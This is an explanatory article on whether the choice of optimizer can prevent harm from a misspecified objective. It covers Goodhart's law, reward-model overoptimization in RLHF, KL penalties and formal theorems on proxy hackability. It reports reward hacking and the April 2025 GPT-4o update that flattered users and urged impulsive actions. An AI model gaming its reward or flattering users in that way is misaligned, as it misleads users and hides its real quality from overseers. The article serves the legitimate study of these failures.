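# Whether the Choice of Optimizer Can Prevent Harm from a Misspecified Objective

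## What a proxy, an optimizer and overoptimization are

Designers of AI systems rarely have a formula for what they want, so they give the system a stand-in, which is an objective that a computer can score and that usually goes up when things get better. Past some point, the stand-in can keep rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. Designers often can't find a better objective, so researchers have also tried keeping the objective and changing the procedure that optimizes it. They have tried making the procedure gentler or more random, or building in uncertainty about what the designers meant.

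YouTube's recommender has used several proxies for what viewers like. It once relied on clicks. In 2011, by its own account, the company learned that a click doesn't mean much, since someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click through several videos of fans talking about it. The company added watch time in 2012 and accepted an immediate 20% drop in views. But people also stay up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because not everyone answers the surveys, a trained model predicts the missing answers, and those predictions are another proxy. Fortune (2019) quoted a spokeswoman who dated the recommender's "focus on satisfaction" to 2016.

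This history doesn't prove that optimizing for watch time did net harm, and YouTube does not say that it did. YouTube reports that demoting tabloid-type videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, so the measure and the goal did not always conflict.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a toy recommender system in which one can calculate a rise and fall. Its designers care about the sum of four quantities: ad revenue (which they infer from watch time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these quantities at 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The system starts out with plenty of diversity and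 well-being.

Suppose, for example, that the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, that none can fall below zero, and that the system raises the two measured attributes at the same rate while taking equally from the other two.

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective (first two) | What the designers want (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
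| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, raising the measured attributes by one point lowers the others by about a seventh of a point, so the early gains are real. By the third row, the same increase lowers the others by seven points. Gaining the last 0.14 points of the objective uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and the designers eventually lost utility with all of them.

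### The terms

True utility is what the designers want, even if no one can write it down or measure it. It is the last column of the table. A proxy is the objective the system actually optimizes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as true utility. The toy objective is misspecified because it ranks the fourth row above the second.

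An optimizer is any procedure that turns an objective into behaviour, such as a training algorithm, a search over possible outputs or a planning rule. That behaviour is a policy, a rule (possibly a random one) that determines what the system does in each situation. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where further gains in the proxy reduce true utility. In the table, every row after the second shows overoptimization.

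Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy by means that lower or bypass true utility, though writers differ on exactly what counts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the term only when the proxy correlates with true reward across the situations and actions that some ordinary base policy produces, and the optimized policy does worse on true reward than that base policy. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as optimizing the exact negative of what one wants, where nobody would say that a reasonable proxy had failed. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but not under heavy optimization. If the first row of the table is the base policy, the fall in true utility from 20 back to 16 is overoptimization, but it also counts as reward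 hacking in their sense only once true utility drops below 16.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for a 1975 article he wrote on British monetary policy.

### Training a language model on a proxy

Many of the experiments on overoptimization use language models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to teach models to summarize Reddit posts. They began with a model that had learned from human-written summaries. Paid labelers then picked the better summary from each of many pairs. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, on these choices to predict which summary a labeler would pick, and its score became the proxy. Finally, the first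 model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against the reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a range of policies to optimize an earlier version of the reward model more and more strongly, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse again. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. Unlike the YouTube history, this experiment measured both the improvement and the decline directly.

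Human judgments are expensive, so later work often replaces the humans with a stronger scoring model, whose score is called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. This method produces precise curves, but, as they acknowledge, the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, pairing a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

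Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it requires no further training. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000.

With either method the starting model serves as the reference policy, the trusted behaviour from which optimization departs. To say how far a new policy has departed, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each possible output $y$, take the density ratio, which is how many times more likely $y$ is under the new policy $\pi$ than under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then take the logarithm and average it over what the new policy does:

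$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a model can answer a question only plainly or with flattery, and the reference policy answers plainly 90% of the time. After training, the split is 50–50. The density ratio for plain answers is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and its natural logarithm is −0.59. For flattery the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. Weighting each logarithm by how often the trained model gives that kind of answer, the KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A policy that hasn't changed has a divergence of zero, and one that always flatters has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3. If the reference policy had flattered only once in a million answers, which is 100,000 times less often, the divergence for constant flattery would be about 13.8,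 or six times as large.

For best-of-n sampling, Stiennon and colleagues give the divergence from the reference policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of about 0.19 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. So even a very large search stays fairly close to the reference policy by this measure.

In RLHF the same quantity can act as a brake. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ for a summary $y$ of a post $x$:

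$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is β times the KL divergence, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the starting model. They added the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had been trained on. But the divergence doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. As Gao and colleagues note, a policy can move far from the starting model in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

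### Three ways a proxy can be wrong

The toy recommender's proxy omits diversity and well-being. These are unmentioned attributes, meaning that they affect true utility but do not enter the proxy, so the optimizer can reduce them without lowering the proxy score.

A proxy can also include all the right goals but weight them wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose objective has to balance arrival time against passenger comfort and traffic law. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI calls this signal "often useful" but believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy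 in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Results from the company's standard evaluations and from a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off.

Then there is measurement error. The simplest kind is random noise, where the proxy equals true utility plus an independent error. Gao and colleagues work out what selection on such a proxy does when both parts follow a normal distribution. If an output scores some amount above average on the proxy, the expected gain in true utility is that amount multiplied by

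$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true utility})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true utility}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The shortfall is harmless, because a higher proxy score still means higher true utility on average. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why gold reward eventually falls in their experiments. They attribute most of the decline to the reward model being pushed outside the range of its training data. In their example, longer answers may really be better within that range, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" keeps rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

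Errors like that are systematic, and an optimizer can exploit them. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues favored longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edit 76.4% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

These faults overlap. Omitting an attribute is formally the same as giving it a weight of zero, and OpenAI's thumbs data probably mismeasured quality as well as getting too much weight, since users sometimes favour an agreeable answer. The distinction still matters in practice because designers can retune a weight they know about and average out random noise with more data, but neither fix helps with an attribute that nobody thought to include.

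### What "choosing another optimizer" can mean

In the narrowest sense, changing the optimizer means using a different procedure to seek the same maximum. One might replace reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, or one training algorithm with another, and still aim for the highest available proxy score. Optimization is complete if the procedure reaches that maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, complete optimization of an incomplete proxy leads to a bad outcome regardless of the procedure used.

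A designer can instead pick a procedure that stops short of the maximum. For example, it might end training early, keep the policy near a reference policy with a KL penalty, or choose at random among actions that score well and that the reference policy might plausibly have taken. In the table, such a procedure would ideally stop near the second row, but that row stands out only in the last column, which the optimizer does not have access to.

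The phrase can also cover an agent with a different decision rule or more information. Laidlaw and colleagues mention proposals in which the system tries to infer the true reward from the proxy, the context and human feedback. Such an agent might treat "maximize watch time" as evidence of what someone wanted when thinking of ordinary viewing habits, and hold back where that evidence seems unlikely to apply.

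It is debatable whether that still counts as changing only the optimizer. If "the objective" means the instruction that the designers wrote down, the agent has the same objective as before and handles it more cleverly. If it means the quantity that the agent's choices actually maximize, the objective has changed from watch time to a best guess at what the designers wanted. The KL penalty is ambiguous in the same way, though less so, since Stiennon and colleagues write it into the reward itself. Whether a better optimizer can make up for a bad proxy therefore depends partly on what counts as the objective. It is more practical to ask what information a proposal uses that the proxy leaves out. An optimizer that only takes another route to the same maximum adds no information. A penalty uses the reference policy, and an agent that infers its goal uses assumptions about the people who wrote the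 proxy, or what they tell it later.

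## When every optimizer that finishes the job ends in harm

The toy recommender illustrates a more general model, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their result about complete optimization.

### The model

In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute the designers care about. True utility $U$ goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that also goes up with every attribute. $C$ can be thought of as the resources a state requires minus the resources available. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

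The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and increases with each one it includes. The system starts in a feasible state and moves continuously through others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route, which can be direct or roundabout. They require only that optimization is complete, so a proxy with no highest value must grow without limit.

Two attributes are enough to show what happens. Let true utility be $s_1 + s_2$, let the constraint be $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} \le 2$, and let the proxy be $s_1$ alone. Neither attribute has a floor yet. Suppose the system starts at (−1, 0.49) and moves along the edge of the feasible region, where it uses the whole budget.

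| $s_1$ (the proxy) | $s_2$ (unmentioned) | True utility | Cost in $s_2$ of one more unit of $s_1$, at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 | 4.4 |
| 0.690 | −5 | −4.31 | 296 |
| 0.693 | −10 | −9.31 | 44,000 |

At first, increasing $s_1$ requires little sacrifice, and the designers gain. The second row is the best state available to them. By the third row, their utility is back to its starting value, and after that it falls without limit.

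The proxy never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). When it is a small distance $\delta$ below that ceiling, true utility on the edge is roughly $\ln(4\delta)$, so each tenfold cut in the gap lowers true utility by another 2.3. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.003 while true utility falls by 5.

### Why the highest scores are bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove (Theorem 1) that if complete optimization converges to a single state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the proxy's maximum.

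That needn't be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for harm. The condition, which concerns the world and the designers' values, is that for every number $u$, the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, which here means a set that includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. The harm is that for every $u$, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute, there is some level $B$ such that, if the attribute's floor lies below $B$, complete optimization eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower.

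To prove that compactness leads to harm, we can set the lowest acceptable utility at any level, such as −0.51, where the designers started in the two-attribute example. The feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set, so one of these acceptable states has the highest proxy score among them. In the example, that state is (0.49, −1).

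Lowering the unmentioned attribute, $s_2$, slightly frees some budget to raise $s_1$, giving, for instance, (0.5, −1.05). This new state is feasible, and its proxy score is higher because $s_1$ rose and the proxy ignores $s_2$. But (0.49, −1) has the highest score of any acceptable state, so no state that scores above 0.49 is acceptable, including the new one. An optimizer that gets arbitrarily close to the proxy's maximum of 0.693 has to pass 0.49, so it must end up in an unacceptable state. The same argument works for any value of $u$, however low, as long as $s_2$ has room to fall.

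Utility eventually stays below the chosen level if the proxy settles at its maximum, and falls below that level from time to time if the proxy only comes near its maximum from time to time. For the other direction of the theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to construct a proxy when compactness fails, along with a route that maximizes it while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

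The proof does not depend on how the system finds its states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the harm occurs "regardless of the optimization algorithm of the robot", using "robot" to mean any AI system.

Compactness is an abstract condition, so they also offer a more recognizable one that guarantees it, Proposition 1. It uses a quantity they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

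This is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on attribute $i$. Compactness holds if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- The cost of raising any attribute by one unit never drops below some fixed positive amount.

The conditions in Proposition 1 are, roughly, that returns diminish, attributes don't interact, and the resources needed to increase an attribute slightly never shrink to almost nothing. The two-attribute example meets the first two but not the third, because increasing $s_2$ slightly takes resources that shrink towards zero as $s_2$ falls. But the conditions are only sufficient, and here we can check compactness directly. Neither attribute can exceed 0.693, so if their sum is at least $u$, neither can be lower than $u -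 0.693$.

The four-attribute recommender is a milder case. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of the theorem, distinguishes two measures of the designers' loss. The "ideal proxy loss" is how far the proxy's optimum falls below the best feasible state, here 20 − 14.14, or 5.86. The "actual proxy loss" is how far the proxy's optimum falls below the starting point, which is 1.86 from a start worth 16. Because no attribute can fall below zero, neither loss can grow further.

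Lower floors wouldn't let the recommender example show unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the recommender meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its constraint squares each attribute, so pushing diversity down to −1 uses as much of the budget as raising it to 1. The model requires the constraint to increase with every attribute, which this one doesn't do below zero. The example still shows the rise and fall well enough.

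### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following:

1. The proxy omits something that matters.
2. Attributes compete for resources, so lowering one always makes room for another.
3. Extreme states are either infeasible or bad (this is compactness).
4. An unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.
5. Optimization is complete.

If the proxy omits nothing and ranks states exactly as true utility does, complete optimization is what the designers want. But wrong weights alone can do harm. In the two-attribute example, suppose the proxy is instead $w s_1 + s_2$, which overweights $s_1$ by a factor of $w$. Complete optimization then ends at a true utility of $\ln\left(4w/(w+1)^2\right)$. Doubling the weight lowers true utility by only 0.12 relative to the best state, while a tenfold error lowers it by 1.1 and a hundredfold error by 3.2. The loss is finite for any fixed weight and grows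 without bound only as the relative weight on $s_2$ approaches zero.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for worlds in which the feasible attribute values are bounded. Fully optimizing a proxy that values every attribute always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can go up without another going down. But if any state on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less to the designers, then there is a proxy that values all the right attributes and still leaves the designers with $\eta$ or less when fully optimized.

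Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Because the frontier includes a state with the most meals and no satisfaction, some proxy that rewards both has its maximum there. This result is weaker than Theorem 2, which covers every proxy that omits an attribute. Cross and colleagues show that a bad weighting exists but don't estimate how likely designers are to choose it.

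For some feasible regions, no bad weighting exists. The simplest example is a rectangle. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ each have a separate cap of 1, every proxy that values both attributes leads to the state (1, 1), which has the most of both. Leaving an attribute out of the proxy need not cause harm either, because the two attributes don't compete. A system that optimizes only $s_1$ can raise it to 1 and leave $s_2$ alone, or it can let $s_2$ fall to −50. Both outcomes get the same score, so the result depends on which of the tied states the optimizer happens to choose. One complete optimizer can therefore be safer than another. This doesn't happen under the theorem's assumptions, because lowering an unmentioned attribute always makes a higher score possible.

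*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the premise of competition to a 1991 result in economics by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the measurable ones. The premise is natural for a recommender, but less so where attributes support each other. If satisfied customers bring in more customers, for instance, a restaurant that maximizes meals served has some reason to keep them satisfied.

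### Extremes and floors

Compactness does not guarantee harm when the world contains an extreme that the designers would like. In an example from Neth, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. The system can trade $x$ for $y$ one for one, and the designers gain from every such trade. If $x$ has a floor of zero, the system ends at (0, 5), which is the best feasible state. If the floor is −100, it ends at (−100, 105), which has a true utility of 110 and is again the best feasible state, even though $x$, the attribute the proxy omits, has collapsed.

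But this safety depends on the proxy as well as the world. If the designers choose $x$ as the proxy instead, the system makes the same trade in reverse, and if $y$ can fall no lower than −100, utility ends at −95. So when compactness fails, some proxies may be harmless, but others can still do great damage.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes too many utility functions. If utility has a lower limit, then for a low enough $u$ every state has a utility of at least $u$. The set in the theorem is then everything the budget allows, which is never compact because attributes can fall without limit and stay within the budget. So Theorem 2 doesn't apply to any utility function with a lower limit, yet the same harm can occur with such a function. For example, applying $1/(1+e^{-U})$ to the utilities in the two-attribute example keeps them between 0 and 1. Utility then starts at 0.38, rises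 to 0.5, and falls to 0.01 and 0.0001 in the last two rows of the table.

The objection is correct about the theorem as stated, but it weakens the proof less. The argument for harm uses compactness only at the lowest level of utility that someone has chosen as acceptable. In the squeezed example, the states worth at least 0.38 still form a compact set, so complete optimization still pushes utility below 0.38. The proof no longer shows that utility falls without limit, because that claim depended on a utility scale with no lower bound.

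Floors matter more in practice. For example, content diversity can't fall below the point where everyone sees the same video. Neth gives a case with the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, floors of zero, a true utility of $x + y$ and $x$ as the proxy. Complete optimization ends at about (4.25, 0), which has a true utility of 4.25. This leaves designers worse off if they started at (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better off if they started at (2, 2), worth 4. The best feasible state is worth 6.64. In the earlier two-attribute example, the proxy's optimum is better than the starting point if the floor for $s_2$ is above −1 and worse if it is below.

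Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and it doesn't show that any real floor is that low. Neth therefore proposes replacing compactness and the low floor with a single condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that complete optimization leaves utility below its starting point, whether or not utility has a lower limit. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Extra papers might make up for some loss of significance per paper, but no number of them would make up for significance falling to its minimum.

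Actual Balance is easier to interpret than compactness, and it describes the actual starting point and floors. But it is very close to the conclusion, because Theorem 1 already establishes that unmentioned attributes go to their floors, and assuming that such states are worse than today leaves little to prove. The dispute is then over the empirical question of whether people can do without the things a given proxy leaves out.

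### When Goodhart's law is mild

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look at where a proxy leads in a world with fixed trade-offs. Other researchers treat the proxy's error as random and study the effect of selecting the highest-scoring candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the true goal plus an error, keep only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score, and steadily shrink that fraction. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful.

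When the goal and the error are independent, the outcome depends on their tails, which describe how often very large values occur. A power law has a heavy tail, so very large values are rare but never negligible.

| True goal | Error | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
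| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide |

The third row is a case of strong Goodhart. When the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to an extremely large error, so we can infer almost nothing about the goal from it. Selection loses everything it had gained but ends up no worse than a random choice.

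Outcomes can be worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. The highest scores then come mostly from terrible candidates, and the average goal value among top-scoring candidates falls without limit as the score rises.

The two-attribute example has a similar link. Its error is the proxy minus true utility, or $s_1 - (s_1 + s_2) = -s_2$, so the error is very large exactly where $s_2$, the attribute the proxy omits, is very negative. Such states score high on the proxy because the attributes compete for resources, and the last gains in $s_1$ use resources taken from $s_2$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that something like this is common. If the goal has a long tail but the proxy does not, the large positive errors are essentially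 the goal's worst outcomes.

Dependence doesn't always cause trouble, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error depend on each other and assume that they are jointly normal. Write $a$ for the variance of the goal, $b$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance. Among candidates with a proxy score above a high threshold $m$, the average goal is then approximately

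$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for cases where the goal varies more than the error. They call the result benign because the average goal grows in proportion to the threshold, so stricter selection always helps, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates shrinks to zero. The numerator $a + c$ is the covariance between goal and proxy, so when the two are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns harmful, however hard one selects on it.

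In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, large errors come with low values of the goal, and the average goal falls towards zero, its minimum, as selection gets stricter. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is surprising because a lighter tail helps when the error is independent of the goal. The thickness of the tail therefore isn't a reliable guide once the error and the goal are linked.

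Little is known about which of these cases describes real proxies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender whose designers know what a user likes but underestimate how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, yet the version with the highest proxy score scores 986 on the true goal, while the best version scores 56,539. They don't regard this as strong evidence about real systems, and one hand-built simulation couldn't provide it. It does show that a proxy that leaves nothing out and gets only one parameter wrong can correlate well with the true goal overall and still fail badly where the proxy score is highest.

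### The one premise about the optimizer

Omission, competition, the value of extreme states and the height of the floors depend on the proxy, the world and what the designers want, so the choice of algorithm does not change them. Only the requirement that optimization is complete concerns the optimizer.

Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as anything that takes a target and an amount of optimizing power and produces a probability distribution over states. At zero power, the distribution must stay as it was. More power must never lower the expected score, and as power grows without limit, all the probability must move to states that score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An optimizer can meet this definition by shifting probability smoothly towards high scores or by jumping straight to the best state. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic only if every such optimizer, from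 every starting distribution, drives true utility to its minimum. This condition doesn't cover optimizers that stop short of the maximum score however much power they have.

In the two-attribute example, the proxy can rise from −1 to 0.693. A system that moves along the edge and stops after 59% of that rise is at (0, 0), the best possible state. If it stops after 88%, the designers are back at their initial utility. A system that achieves 95% of the possible gain has already done harm, so stopping short is not safe in itself. The theorem can't distinguish these cases because it concerns only the limit. Neth points out that, without further assumptions about the optimizer's route, it also doesn't show how soon the harm arrives. Two algorithms that both finish can differ greatly in how long they spend near maximum utility.

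Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose restricting side effects or letting people revise the proxy, rather than looking for a better search method. But other models support the idea that weaker optimization can help. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy for good outcomes. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and only competent behaviour can lead to catastrophe. They note that most reward hacking researchers have documented so far has been benign.

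They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent that is penalized for its KL divergence from the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the environment or the designers' wishes. As long as some of those uninformed behaviours would turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and optimization strength beats all of them on average. This holds even if the proxy carries almost no information about what the designers want. But Marklund and colleagues don't show how designers could find such a combination.

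## How accurate a proxy must be before strong optimization is safe

Designers wouldn't need to find the right amount of optimization if their proxy were safe to optimize without limit. A perfect copy of true utility would be safe, but nobody can write one, so designers need to know how much a proxy can differ from true utility and still be safe.

### Proxies that no optimizer can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of a safe proxy. They compare the proxy with true utility over some set of policies, and call the pair hackable if the two rank any policies in opposite orders. If $J(\pi)$ is the total score that policy $\pi$ earns on average, this means that the set contains two policies for which

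$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy and the true objective are an unhackable pair if switching from one policy to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the true one. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score when the designers prefer one of them.

The definition of an unhackable proxy does not depend on the optimizer. Skalse and colleagues defined it this way because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training algorithm will pass through, or when it will suddenly improve. If a proxy is unhackable, any policy that scores higher on it than the starting policy is at least as good for the designers, whatever procedure found it.

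The main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its score is the sum of the values of those rooms.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Policies ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen |
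| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen only |

The proxy in the first row is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. This doesn't contradict the theorem on complete optimization, because the rooms don't compete for resources and the robot can clean all three. Roughly, an omission is safe here if the things the proxy leaves out together matter no more than any one thing it includes. But the last two rows differ only in the true value of the kitchen, so designers who are unsure of that value can't tell whether their proxy is safe.

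### What changes when policies can be random

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days, and that we use the safe-looking proxy from the first row. One policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, so it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and true utility. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on true utility. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but has less than half the true utility of the second, so the proxy and true utility are now a hackable pair.

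Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that include all random ones. They prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true utility does, or if either the proxy or true utility gives every policy the same score. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they don't assume diminishing returns or competition between attributes.

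The cleaning robot shows why. A random policy consists of three probabilities, one for each room, so we can picture it as a point in a cube. Both scores are weighted sums of those probabilities, so each score rises fastest in one fixed direction. From a point inside the cube, we can change the policy slightly in any direction. Unless both scores rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. For example, cleaning the attic 5 percentage points more often and the kitchen 10 points less often raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers true utility by 0.05. The same argument applies in larger environments, where average scores are weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each state.

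The argument applies to any set of policies that contains a small region in which the policy can move in every direction. Many natural limits on the optimizer leave such a region. Skalse and colleagues consider allowing only policies whose proxy scores are close to the best, and allowing only policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets contain such a region. By the same reasoning, so does the set of all policies within some fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Limits like these may reduce how much harm an optimizer can do, but they can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

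A finite set of policies is different because there are gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to true utility. They find one by starting from true utility and gradually changing it until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. An unhackable proxy is allowed to have such a tie. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment.

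*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem. The original required only two policies that behave differently. But if there are exactly two policies and the designers prefer one of them, any non-trivial proxy either agrees with the designers completely or reverses their preference. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' frequencies of states and actions don't all lie on one line. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan using an imperfect model of their environment, and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets.

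Even the corrected theorem offers designers limited help, because it shows only that a safe proxy exists. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. They find that a simplified proxy can give two of the policies the same score, but one that gives three the same score must give all four the same score. To find the safe simplification, designers would already need to know most of the true ranking. Models stored on a computer also have finitely many possible settings, but there are so many that an inexact proxy is likely to rank some pair of them in the wrong order.

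Restricting which policies an optimizer can reach makes a proxy unhackable only if the restriction removes at least one policy from every pair that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Choosing that restriction requires information about true utility that the proxy doesn't contain. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that designers can't make a proxy safe just by keeping its task narrow. If the proxy describes one task and true utility covers everything people value, the proxy is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies.

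However, this standard is very demanding, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one, and a reversal counts even if no optimizer would ever encounter it. For instance, a dishwashing proxy presumably gives no credit for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition ignores most such reversals, because a proxy fails only if its best policy is worse than the base policy. The proxy that omits the kitchen therefore fails only if the base policy is worth more than 2, since the proxy's best policies always clean the attic and bedroom. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser test and proves that the proxies it corrects pass.

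### Small errors and large losses

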